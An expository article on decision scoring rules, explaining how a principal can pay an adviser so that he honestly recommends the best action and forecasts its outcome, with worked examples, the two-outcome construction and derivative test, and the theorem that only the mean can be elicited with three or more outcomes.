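# Decision scoring rules beyond yes-or-no outcomes: paying an adviser for a recommendation and a forecast

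## The setting: one adviser, one decision, one observed outcome

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The principal, who needs the advice, follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the adviser based on the forecast and the outcome. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, introduces the problem with a firm that faces a large strategic choice. The firm hires an expert who knows more than it does but is still uncertain how any option will turn out. It can make his payment depend on his report and on what the firm is later worth, but not on how the option it rejected would have turned out, because nobody will find that out.

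The subject grew out of work on forecasting. Since 1950 meteorologists and statisticians have studied how to grade forecasters so that they do best by stating what they believe. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to do something similar for decisions. In 1999 he proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each available option before the principal picks one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) recounts that Hanson did not analyse the incentives of such markets, and that Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders in them could gain by misreporting.

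The principal (she) chooses one action from a finite list of at least two. The action leads, partly by chance, to one outcome from a finite list, and a utility function u gives the value of each outcome to her. If the principal is a firm, u can be profit. She wants the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She does not know these probabilities. The adviser (he) has beliefs about them, given by a distribution P(· | a) over outcomes for every action a.

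The adviser is risk-neutral, so he ranks payments by their expected value alone, and he has no stake in the decision apart from his payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) instead studies an expert who prefers some decisions to others and will distort his forecast to bring them about. Chen and colleagues also assume that the adviser already holds his beliefs and spends nothing to form them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full model, the principal may see further evidence between hearing the report and acting, but the version without this evidence is enough to begin with.

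### Scoring a forecast of something nobody controls

Leave the decision aside for a moment and suppose the adviser only forecasts tomorrow's weather. A scoring rule S(p, i) pays him according to the forecast p, a list of probabilities, and the outcome i that then occurs. If his real belief is q, his expected payment for announcing p is

S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ S(p, i).

The rule is proper if announcing q is always among his best choices, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and every q. It is strictly proper if any other announcement earns him less. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it gives him no reason to be accurate.

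The oldest example is the Brier or quadratic score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its reward form it pays

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ².

Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If he says so, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and he receives 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry. The expected payment is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Other announcements do worse:

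| Announced chance of rain | Payment if rain | Payment if dry | Expected payment, true belief 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If the adviser exaggerates the chance of rain, he earns a little more when it rains and loses a great deal when it stays dry. Making a payment rule proper takes some care. Suppose the principal paid him the probability he had given to the outcome that occurred. If he believed the chance of rain was 0.7, he would expect 0.58 from reporting it honestly and 0.70 from announcing that rain was certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that is not proper.

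*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that most recent work treats a score as a penalty to minimise, while Gneiting and Raftery treat it as a reward. The reward form suits an adviser who is paid, but the choice makes no substantive difference. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the two-outcome Brier penalty as (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The payments in the table are 1 minus twice that penalty. Multiplying a score by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change how reports rank.

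### Why every proper rule comes from a convex function

Each possible report p works like a ticket that pays S(p, i) if outcome i occurs. To someone with belief q, the ticket's expected value is Σ qᵢ S(p, i). For a fixed ticket, this is a straight-line function of q, or a flat plane when there are more than two outcomes. Under a proper rule, no ticket has a higher expected value to this person than the ticket for q. His expected score from reporting honestly, G(q), is therefore the height of the highest line at q. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex.

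The line for report p touches G at p and lies nowhere above it. The slope of such a line is a subgradient of G at p, written G′(p). Where G is smooth there is only one such slope, the ordinary derivative; at a kink, several slopes qualify. Reading the payments off the line gives the general form of a proper score:

S(p, i) = G(p) + G′(p) · (eᵢ − p).

Here eᵢ is the outcome written as a forecast, with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The adviser receives the score he would expect from honestly reporting the belief he announced, plus an adjustment for how the outcome differed from that belief. The adjustment is zero on average if he told the truth.

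The converse also holds: any convex function G gives a payment rule under which the adviser cannot expect to gain by lying. The rule pays an adviser who reports p according to a line that touches G at p and never rises above G. If his belief is q, his expected payment is the height of that line at q. This equals G(q) if he reports q and is at most G(q) if he reports anything else. The difference is what he expects to lose by lying. If G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight segments, each line touches G only once, so every lie lowers his expected payment.

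The Brier score in the rain example comes from G(p) = Σ pⱼ², which for a chance of rain p is p² + (1 − p)², with slope 4p − 2. At 0.7 the height is 0.58 and the slope is 0.8, so the payment is 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 for rain and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 for a dry day, as before. At 0.9 the height is 0.82 and the slope is 1.6. The tangent line at 0.9 therefore has height 0.82 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.50 at 0.7, which is the payment the adviser expects if he believes 0.7 and says 0.9.

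John McCarthy stated the result in 1956. According to Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, McCarthy gave no proof, and Hendrickson and Buehler later supplied a full one. Leonard Savage developed the representation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and extended it to general outcome spaces.

### When the report picks the action

All of this still holds when the decision does not affect the outcome. Suppose the principal wants a rain forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her choice does not change the weather, so the forecast can be tested whatever she does. Dawid and Musio show that virtually any problem of this kind yields a proper scoring rule. The principal takes the act that would be best if the forecast were true, and the forecaster bears the resulting loss. He cannot expect to reduce that loss by misreporting his beliefs, because an honest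 forecast leads her to the act he considers best. The rule need not be strictly proper, since forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 may both lead her to carry the umbrella and give him the same loss.

When a firm decides whether to launch a product, its choice determines which outcome it observes. If it launches, it learns the profit from launching but not the profit from waiting. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, explain that the principal makes one decision and so can sample from only one of the conditional distributions, which means that an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best policy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces the same failure to the effect of advice on the observation process. The adviser controls both what he says about an action and which action's forecast can be checked against a result. If the principal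 pays for accuracy, the adviser can have a reason to steer her towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict, even when there are only two outcomes.

The principal can restore the ordinary incentives by randomising. Chen and colleagues have her take every action with positive probability, so she must sometimes take one she believes to be bad. They concede that this is "certainly not ideal" and that her promise to do it may not be credible. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that she always follows the recommendation, and look for payments that work under that restriction.

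Their object is the decision scoring rule. Without evidence it is a function s(P̂, ω), where P̂ is the forecast that the adviser reports for the recommended action and ω is the outcome that follows. The name of the action does not appear in the formula. The recommendation affects his pay only by changing the odds of the various outcomes. The rule is proper if, whatever he believes, some honest report does at least as well as every other report:

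E[s(P̂, ω) | â] ≤ E[s(P*, ω) | a*].

On the left, the adviser recommends any action â with any forecast P̂. On the right, he recommends an action a* that he believes is best for the principal, with his true forecast P* for it. Both averages use his true beliefs about the recommended action. The definition says "some" honest report because two actions may tie for best, and then recommending either is honest.

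Properness only removes reasons to lie. For positive reasons to tell the truth the principal needs strictness, and since the report has several parts she may get it for one part and not for another:

- A proper rule is strictly proper for the recommendation if recommending anything less than a best action lowers the expected payment.
- It is strictly proper for the mean if misstating the expected utility of the recommended action lowers it.
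- It is strictly proper for the distribution if any false forecast of the recommended action's outcome lowers it, including a forecast that has the right mean.

When there are only two possible outcomes and they differ in value, the mean determines the distribution. With a third outcome, it no longer does. For example, a mean of 5 may come from a certain 5 or from a fair coin toss between 0 and 10. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can then be strict about the mean but not, in general, about the rest of the distribution.

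### A firm that may launch or wait

A small example will serve throughout. A firm can Launch a product or Wait, and its profit will be 0, 5 or 10. The adviser believes the following, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 5 | Chance of 10 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 24 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

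The firm wants the higher mean, so the honest recommendation is Launch.

If the firm cares only about getting that recommendation, it can simply give the adviser a fixed share of the profit. With a tenth, he expects 0.6 from Launch and 0.5 from Wait, so he recommends Launch. In general, a share c of the utility y pays cy, so his expected payment is c times the principal's expected utility. For any positive c, he therefore ranks the actions as she would if she knew what he knows, which makes the share proper and strictly proper for the recommendation. A negative share would make him look for the worst action, and a share of zero is another flat fee.

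The share doesn't have to be large either. In the model a thousandth of the profit works as well as a tenth, but this assumes that the adviser gets his knowledge without spending money or effort. The model also relies on him being risk-neutral. Suppose he valued a payment at its square root and had no other income. A tenth of the profit from Launch would then be worth 0.6 × √1 = 0.60 to him, against √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for the certain payment from Wait, so he would recommend Wait. Chen and colleagues defend assuming risk-neutrality in settings where the adviser's reward is fairly small, which is some reason to keep the share small.

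The profit share does not get the firm a forecast. The adviser receives a tenth of the profit whether he describes Launch correctly, calls it a certain success or gives no description at all. A firm that has to plan for the result, by borrowing money or hiring staff, would like to know whether the mean is 6 or 9, and might well want to know about the 0.4 chance of earning nothing.

Adding a bonus for accuracy, the obvious repair, removes the incentive that the profit share gave the adviser to recommend the more profitable decision. If the bonus is the Brier score over the three profit levels, an honest forecast of Launch has an expected score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while an honest forecast of Wait scores a certain 1. Together with a tenth of the profit, the adviser expects 1.12 from Launch and 1.50 from Wait, so he recommends Wait and gives a truthful forecast.

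Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size makes this adviser prefer Launch again, with an expected payment of 0.652 against 0.600 for Wait. But the firm has to fix the formula before it knows what he believes. If he gave Launch a 0.49 chance of a profit of 0 and a 0.51 chance of 10, its mean profit would be 5.1 and it would still be the right choice, yet he would expect about 0.56 from recommending it and 0.60 from recommending Wait. The same problem arises with a bonus of any size. When the mean profit from Launch is above 5 but close enough to it, his share of the extra profit is smaller than the extra bonus he expects from recommending Wait, whose outcome he can predict with certainty.

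## Two outcomes: how to build and check a score

When an action can only succeed or fail, its chance of success describes it completely. The principal can then pay for an accurate forecast without giving the adviser a reason to recommend a worse action, provided she chooses the payments carefully. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm worked out this case in their 2010 paper *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer believe was the first to study proper decision scoring rules.

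Suppose the firm now cares only about reaching a profit target this year. Reaching it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, so an action's expected utility is its chance of success. In Othman and Sandholm's model, the adviser reports this chance for every action, and the principal chooses an action using a decision rule that the adviser knows in advance. The rule is deterministic if the same report always leads to the same action. Their main example, MAX, picks the action with the highest reported chance of success, so the adviser recommends an action by giving it the highest number.

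### Why the principal cannot pay for every forecast

Ideally, any false number in the report would lower the adviser's expected payment, even one about an action the principal does not take. Othman and Sandholm prove, with a simple counting argument, that no deterministic decision rule allows this.

Suppose the adviser can report 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for Launch and the same for Wait, so there are nine possible reports. Whatever rule the principal uses, at least five of the nine lead to the same action. Suppose that action is Launch. Those five reports contain at most three different numbers for Launch, so two of them, A and B, must have the same number for Launch and differ only in their number for Wait.

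An adviser who believes A and an adviser who believes B hold the same view of Launch. Both reports lead to Launch, so the two advisers expect the same payment as each other from reporting A, and likewise from reporting B. A strict rule would have to make the first adviser expect more from A than from B and the second expect more from B than from A, which no payments can do. With n actions there are 3ⁿ such reports, and more than three of them lead to the same action, so the argument still works. A principal who sometimes randomises can avoid this problem.

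Othman and Sandholm therefore settle for a weaker standard, which they call quasi-strict properness. An honest report must still be among the best paid, but a false forecast has to lower the adviser's pay only if it concerns the action the principal takes. The adviser need not lose anything by misreporting his forecast for Wait, as long as the principal still launches.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, found that the original definition fails when two actions tie. Suppose the adviser believes that both actions have a 0.5 chance, and that the principal would launch if he reported this. If he instead reports 0.4 for Launch and 0.5 for Wait, she waits, and he expects to earn the same as he would by reporting honestly. Even the score that Othman and Sandholm recommend therefore violates the original definition. Chen and Kash instead apply the strict requirement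 to the action that the report leads to. His forecast for Wait is honest, so the false number for Launch does not violate their definition.

### What the payment can depend on

Under a proper rule, an honest adviser's expected pay cannot depend on his forecast for the action the principal rejects. The adviser who believes A and the adviser who believes B must each expect at least as much from reporting his own belief as from reporting the other's. They agree on the expected payment from each report, so A and B must have the same expected payment.

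Report A can pay more than B on success and less on failure, with the same average, only if the honest expected score has a kink at the reported chance. The expected payment from each report, plotted against the true chance that Launch succeeds, is a straight line. Neither line can rise above the honest expected score, and both touch it at the reported chance. If the score is smooth there, only one line can do this, so A and B pay the same in both outcomes. Even at a kink, the principal would gain nothing from paying them differently.

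She can therefore write the score as two functions of p, the forecast for the chosen action: f(p) is the payment if the action succeeds and g(p) is the payment if it fails. The honest expected score, which the previous section called G, is then

G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

Under MAX, honest forecasts of the same probability must also earn the same expected score, whichever action the adviser recommends. If an honest 0.6 for Launch earned more than an honest 0.6 for Wait, an adviser who thought Wait very slightly better would still steer the principal to Launch.

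The decision rule has to fit the payments too. Suppose the firm dislikes launching and does so only if the adviser's reported probability of success for Launch exceeds the one for Wait by at least 0.2. The adviser believes these probabilities are 0.59 for Launch and 0.40 for Wait, so if he reports honestly, the firm waits. Under the score with G(p) = p², derived below, his expected payment is then 0.16. If he instead reports 0.61 for Launch, the firm launches and his expected payment rises to about 0.35.

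To remove this temptation, the principal would need G to have the same value on both sides of every point where her decision switches, which here means G(0.6) = G(0.4). If G rises throughout, the two values can be equal only where the two chances are equal. Othman and Sandholm conclude that the decision must switch only at equal chances, which is why they concentrate on MAX.

This result holds for a score that rises with the chance of success and uses the same payment formula for every action. Chen and Kash report it as a condition on all deterministic rules, but one of their own examples is an exception. They construct a quasi-strictly proper score for a principal who picks the action whose chance of success is farthest from 0.5. She switches between an action at 0.7 and an action at 0.3, and the score works because G(p) = (p − 0.5)² has the same value at both. The condition can also fail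 when the payment formula differs between actions. The firm that dislikes launching could pay so that an honest forecast p for Launch earns p² in expectation and an honest forecast q for Wait earns (q + 0.2)². The adviser would then prefer Launch exactly when the firm does.

### Why the usual scores fail

A score that works well for ordinary forecasts can fail badly here. The logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, is strictly proper for ordinary forecasts. Suppose the principal pays this score plus 1, and the adviser believes that Launch has a 0.5 chance of success and Wait has a 0.25 chance.

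If he reports honestly under MAX, the principal launches and he expects

1 + 0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 = 1 + log 0.5.

With natural logarithms this is about 0.31. If he instead reports 0.2 for Launch and a truthful 0.25 for Wait, the principal waits and he expects

1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75.

This comes to about 0.44, so the adviser earns more by lying. The same is true with base-10 logarithms, where the two figures are about 0.70 and 0.76. The adviser talks the principal out of the better action because the worse action's failure is easier to predict.

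The adviser can use the same manoeuvre whenever G is higher at some chance q than at a larger chance p. If he believes that the two actions have chances p and q, he can understate the better action's chance until the principal takes the other, and collect G(q) instead of G(p). So G must never fall as the chance of success rises. Under a quasi-strict score, G also cannot stay level over any stretch. The line for each forecast touches G only once, so G is strictly convex and would dip between any two points of equal height. The honest expected score must therefore rise all the way from 0 to 1.

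This rules out every symmetric score. Gneiting and Raftery call a score symmetric if relabelling the outcomes doesn't change it, which for two outcomes means f(p) = g(1 − p). Then G(p) = G(1 − p), so an action with a 0.3 chance of success earns the adviser as much as one with a 0.7 chance. *Beyond Self-Resolution* still cites this impossibility as a basic limit on paying for recommendations. The table compares the honest expected scores of three standard symmetric rules with p². The spherical score pays the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.

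| Score | True chance 0.25 | True chance 0.50 | True chance 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Logarithmic plus 1 (natural logs) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Score with G(p) = p² | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Winkler's 1994 paper *Evaluating Probabilities* observed that the scoring rules then in use always gave a perfectly calibrated forecaster the lowest expected score at a probability of one-half. It developed a family of asymmetric rules to measure forecasting skill better and make scores from different situations more comparable, and applied a quadratic rule from that family to a large set of rain forecasts. Asymmetry alone does not make a score suitable for decisions. The curve G(p) = (p − 0.2)² is asymmetric, but it pays an expected 0.01 for an honest forecast of 0.1 and nothing for an honest forecast of 0.2, so the adviser earns more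 by recommending the worse of two poor actions.

### Building a score from a rising curve

The principal can start from G and work back to the payments. She chooses any strictly convex curve that rises over the whole range from 0 to 1, and sets

f(p) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p) and g(p) = G(p) − p G′(p).

The two formulas give the heights, at true chances of 1 and 0, of the line that touches G at p. Gneiting and Raftery give the same pair of formulas for ordinary yes-or-no forecasts. For decisions, the only new requirement is that G must rise.

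To see why that suffices, suppose the adviser recommends an action whose true chance is q. If he reports q, his expected payment is G(q). If he reports any other number, he expects less, because the line for that report lies below G at q. Recommending a worse action also lowers G(q), because q is lower and G rises. So he does best by recommending the best action and reporting its true chance.

The curve G(p) = p² has slope 2p and gives Othman and Sandholm's quadratic rule:

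f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and g(p) = −p².

An adviser who reports r for an action with true chance p expects

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = p² − (p − r)².

A forecast that is off by 0.1 in either direction lowers the adviser's expected payment by 0.01. Suppose he believes that Launch has a 0.5 chance of success and Wait has a 0.25 chance. If he reports both honestly, he expects to earn 0.25. If he reports Wait truthfully but understates Launch enough that the principal chooses Wait, he expects 0.0625. If he instead gets Wait chosen by claiming it has a 0.51 chance, he expects to lose about 0.005. He pays up to 1 when an action fails, so a principal who wants no negative payments can add 1 to both f and g without changing any incentive.

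The quadratic rule is closely related to the Brier score. In the reward form of the previous section, the Brier score has G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5. If the principal adds a payment of 2 whenever the action succeeds, the honest expected score becomes 1 + 2p², which is twice that of Othman and Sandholm's rule, plus a constant. A bonus for rain would not affect what a forecaster says, because he cannot make it rain. But an adviser's recommendation can affect the chance of success, so the bonus makes him want the action that is most likely to succeed.

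With three profit levels, no share of the profit was large enough to offset a Brier bonus for every possible belief. With two outcomes, the adviser can gain only a limited amount of predictability by recommending an option that is slightly less likely to succeed. The expected Brier score from an honest forecast falls by at most 2 per unit increase in the probability of success, so a success payment of 2 is enough to offset the fall. For the spherical score, a success payment of 1 is enough.

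No finite payment fixes the logarithmic score over the whole range, because the slope of its honest expected score falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero. If the principal knows that every action has at least a 0.01 chance of success, and accepts only reports of at least 0.01, a payment of about 4.6 in natural-log units is enough.

### The derivative test

A principal who has been handed a pair of payment functions will want to check them without reconstructing G. Othman and Sandholm give a test for payments that are differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly with the report. An adviser who believes p and reports r expects

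V(r) = p f(r) + (1 − p) g(r).

If honesty is best, the slope of V must be zero at r = p, so

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

Rearranging this gives the printed condition f′(p)/g′(p) = (p − 1)/p. A small increase in the forecast changes the payments on success and failure in opposite directions, and when the forecast equals the adviser's true belief, the two changes cancel on average.

Their other condition is f(p) > g(p), so that success always pays more than failure. The reason appears when one differentiates G:

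G′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p).

The last two terms cancel by the condition just derived, so G′(p) = f(p) − g(p). The honest expected score therefore rises with p exactly when the rule pays more for success than for failure.

The quadratic rule passes the check. The difference f(p) − g(p) is 2p, which is positive for every forecast above zero, and equality at p = 0 is allowed. The slopes are f′(p) = 2(1 − p) and g′(p) = −2p, and their ratio is (p − 1)/p.

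### The missing sign

The expected payment has zero slope at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and the two printed conditions don't distinguish between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Othman and Sandholm seem to have forgotten a third condition, that f must rise with the forecast.

The following pair of payments shows what can go wrong without it:

f(p) = (1 − p)² + 2 and g(p) = p².

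Success always pays more than failure, since f(p) − g(p) = 3 − 2p, which is at least 1. The slopes are f′(p) = −2(1 − p) and g′(p) = 2p, so their ratio is again (p − 1)/p. The pair satisfies both printed conditions. But an adviser with belief p who reports r expects

3p − p² + (p − r)²,

and now the squared error adds to his pay. If he believes 0.5, his prospects are:

| Reported chance | Expected payment, true belief 0.5 |
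|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.49 |

An honest forecast earns the adviser the least. He can still earn more by recommending a better action, because forecasting a chance near 1 for an action whose true chance is p pays him about 1 + p on average. Under MAX, the principal might therefore get good recommendations but worthless forecasts for years.

The condition f′ > 0 excludes such cases completely. The slope condition says that g′(r) = −r f′(r)/(1 − r). Substituting this into the slope of V gives

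V′(r) = f′(r) (p − r)/(1 − r).

If f′ is positive, the adviser's expected payment rises as his report increases towards the truth and falls once he passes it, so the truth is the best report in the whole range. If f′ is negative, the payment falls until the report reaches the truth and rises after that, so he does best by reporting one of the extremes.

The oversight was more in how the test was stated than in the reasoning behind it. Chen and Kash say that one of Othman and Sandholm's proofs relies on an unstated condition on second derivatives, p f″(p) + (1 − p) g″(p) < 0. This is equivalent to the missing sign condition, because differentiating the slope condition shows that the left-hand side equals −f′(p)/(1 − p), which is negative exactly when f′ is positive. The left-hand side is −2 for the quadratic rule and 2 for the faulty pair.

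The correct sign was also available in much older work on forecasting. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, trace the derivative test for two-outcome forecasts to Shuford and colleagues, who published it in 1966. In terms of payments instead of losses, the version that Reid and Williamson give is

f′(p)/(1 − p) = −g′(p)/p = w(p),

where w is a weight function that must not be negative. The equality of the two fractions is Othman and Sandholm's ratio condition, and the sign of w supplies what their statement lacks. The score is strict for the forecast if w is positive on some part of every interval, however short, so an isolated zero does no damage.

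### Choosing where accuracy pays

The weight function helps the principal design a score as well as check one. An adviser who believes p but reports r loses the area under w(t)|p − t| between r and p, so w determines how heavily the score penalizes errors in each part of the range. The quadratic rule has w = 2 everywhere, so an error of 0.1 carries the same penalty anywhere in the range. The logarithmic score has w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1.

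Suppose the firm mainly wants precise forecasts for actions that are likely to succeed, because those are the ones for which it will hire staff. It could choose w(t) = 6t. Adding up the slopes from zero, as in Reid and Williamson's integral formulas, gives

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ and g(p) = −2p³,

with an honest expected score of p³. An adviser who believes 0.9 and says 0.8 now loses about 0.025, while one who believes 0.2 and says 0.1 loses 0.004. The quadratic rule would cost either of them 0.01.

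The weight doesn't determine the gap between the success payment and the failure payment at a forecast of zero. Since the gap f(p) − g(p) grows at the rate w(p), it widens as p increases. If f(0) is at least g(0), success pays more than failure at every higher forecast. The principal can therefore choose the weight to suit her need for accuracy, then set f(0) high enough to protect the recommendation.

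### A checklist for a two-outcome score

For a principal who wants the action most likely to succeed, and payments that are continuous from 0 to 1 and differentiable in between:

- Pay according to the forecast for the recommended action and whether that action succeeds, with the same formula for every action.
- Check that p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.
- Check that f rises with p. The previous condition then makes g fall.
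- Check that f(0) is at least g(0).
- If the payments have jumps or kinks, compute G(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) instead. Check that it is strictly convex and rising, and that the straight line from g(p) at a true chance of 0 to f(p) at a true chance of 1 never goes above it.

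## Three or more outcomes: why only the mean can be elicited

With two outcomes, the principal could get both a good recommendation and an accurate forecast by making G, the adviser's expected score from honest reporting, strictly convex and increasing in the chance of success. Once an action can lead to three or more outcomes, no rule can do both for the whole forecast. A proper rule can still lower the adviser's expected pay for misstating the mean, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some special cases, it cannot do so for misstating anything else about the distribution.

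### The Brier score and the predictable action

The natural mistake is to apply the Brier score to the forecast for the recommended action and pay nothing else. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example there are m possible outcomes. The best action makes all of them equally likely, and another action leads to a bad outcome with certainty. An honest forecast of the best action pays

2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m,

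whichever outcome occurs. An honest forecast of the bad action pays 2 − 1 = 1. If there are ten outcomes, the adviser gives up nine-tenths of his possible pay by recommending the best action.

The firm that may launch or wait has the same problem. An honest forecast scores 0.52 for Launch and 1 for Wait, so the adviser does best by recommending Wait, and the firm gets an accurate forecast for the wrong choice. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes this as a basic conflict of interest, because an adviser who wants to predict accurately benefits from steering the principal towards more predictable actions.

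An extra payment for success fixed the Brier score when there were two outcomes, because two actions with nearly the same chance of success have nearly the same distribution. With three profit levels, however, two actions can have nearly the same mean but very different distributions.

### Lines of equal mean

A forecast for three profit levels contains two free numbers, since the third probability has to bring the total to 1. One can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for a certain profit of 0, 5 and 10. All the forecasts with a mean of 6 lie on one straight line across this triangle. Writing the chances of 0, 5 and 10 in that order, they are

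(0.4 − t/2, t, 0.6 − t/2), for t between 0 and 0.8.

Increasing t moves probability to the middle profit and takes half of it from each extreme, which leaves the mean where it was. Three points on the line show how much can change along it:

| Chances of 0, 5 and 10 | Mean | Variance | Expected Brier score if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0.6), which is Launch | 6 | 24 | 0.52 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 6 | 14 | 0.36 |
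| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 6 | 4 | 0.68 |

Each of the other means between 0 and 10 has its own line, parallel to this one. With two outcomes the triangle shrinks to a segment, and each mean corresponds to one point on it. With more than three outcomes the lines become planes or higher-dimensional slices. A forecast over ten profit levels has nine free numbers, and fixing the mean still leaves eight.

The firm cares only about which line an action lies on. Adding a share of the profit to the Brier score raises the adviser's expected pay by the same amount for every action on a line, so the differences in the last column remain. Therefore no share of the profit, however large, could make the Brier bonus work for every possible belief.

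### Why equal means must earn equal pay

Under a proper rule, the adviser must earn the same from two actions with equal means. This requirement comes from actions whose means are almost equal. The definition of a proper rule does not impose it directly, because when two actions tie, recommending either is honest, even if the adviser prefers one.

Suppose an honest forecast of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) earned the adviser 0.01 more than an honest forecast of Launch. A slightly improved Launch, with a 0.6001 chance of earning 10 and a 0.3999 chance of earning nothing, has a mean of 6.001, so the firm should prefer it to any action with a mean of 6. The adviser will recommend it only if the improvement adds at least 0.01 to his expected pay. An improvement a thousand times smaller would still have to add at least 0.01.

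To turn this into a proof, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare every action with a gamble that yields the best outcome with chance p and the worst otherwise. In the firm's case, the gamble pays 10 with chance p and 0 otherwise. If p is above 0.6, the gamble is better than any action with a mean of 6, so an honest forecast of the gamble must earn at least as much as an honest forecast of that action. If p is below 0.6, it must earn at most as much. When p is exactly 0.6, the gamble is Launch, and its honest score must equal the score of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) unless the gamble's score jumps at that point.

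A jump is impossible because G is convex, so its slope never falls as p increases. If the curve jumped upwards, it would have to stay infinitely steep from there on. If it jumped downwards, it would have to have been falling infinitely steeply all the way to that point. So Launch and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) earn the same, and the same comparison works for any other action with a mean of 6.

The argument requires the rule to be proper whatever the adviser believes. If the firm knew that its best option beat every other by at least some fixed amount, it could safely add a small bonus for accuracy. The argument also requires the firm to rank actions by their means alone. For principals with certain other preferences, Chen and colleagues construct rules that elicit the whole distribution.

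This rules out a rule that is strict about the whole distribution, because such a rule needs a strictly convex G, while G has to be constant along every line of equal mean. The Brier score violates this condition, since its honest expected score is 0.52, 0.36 and 0.68 at the three points in the table, which all have the same mean. The logarithmic and spherical scores are also strictly convex, so they fail for the same reason.

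### Why a false forecast with the right mean costs nothing

A rule that isn't strict about all false forecasts might still punish some of them. To see which ones, suppose that under some proper rule every honest forecast with a mean of 6 earns an expected 0.6. The adviser believes Launch has the probabilities described, (0.4, 0, 0.6), but considers reporting (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) instead.

His false report, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), lies exactly halfway between his belief and the third forecast in the table, (0, 0.8, 0.2). Its expected payment to someone who believed it would be 0.6. This is the average of its expected payments to our adviser and to someone who believes (0, 0.8, 0.2). Neither of those payments can exceed 0.6, because the rule is proper and both people would expect 0.6 from an honest report. Since the two payments average 0.6, both must equal 0.6, so the adviser expects the same from the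 lie as from the truth.

The general proof has the same form. Let P be the adviser's belief and P̂ a report with the same mean, and suppose that P̂ gives a positive chance to every outcome that P considers possible. Subtract a small multiple k of P from P̂. If k is small enough, nothing becomes negative, and rescaling the remainder gives a distribution P′ with

P̂ = kP + (1 − k)P′.

Since P and P̂ have the same mean, P′ has it too. Write V(P̂, P) for the expected payment from reporting P̂ when P is true. Then

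G(P̂) = k V(P̂, P) + (1 − k) V(P̂, P′) ≤ k G(P) + (1 − k) G(P′) = G(P̂).

The inequality holds because the rule is proper, and the last step holds because honest forecasts with equal means earn the same. The first and last expressions are equal, so the inequality must be an equality. Since k is positive, V(P̂, P) must equal G(P). This is Oesterheld and Conitzer's central theorem in the version without evidence, which they state for means strictly between the lowest and highest possible utility.

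The adviser believes that Launch has a 0.4 chance of earning nothing. Under any proper rule, he could report this chance as 0.01, with 0.78 for a profit of 5 and 0.21 for a profit of 10, and expect the same payment as for an honest report. The mean is still 6, but the reported variance is 4.5 when he believes it is 24. This report would badly mislead a firm deciding how much to borrow.

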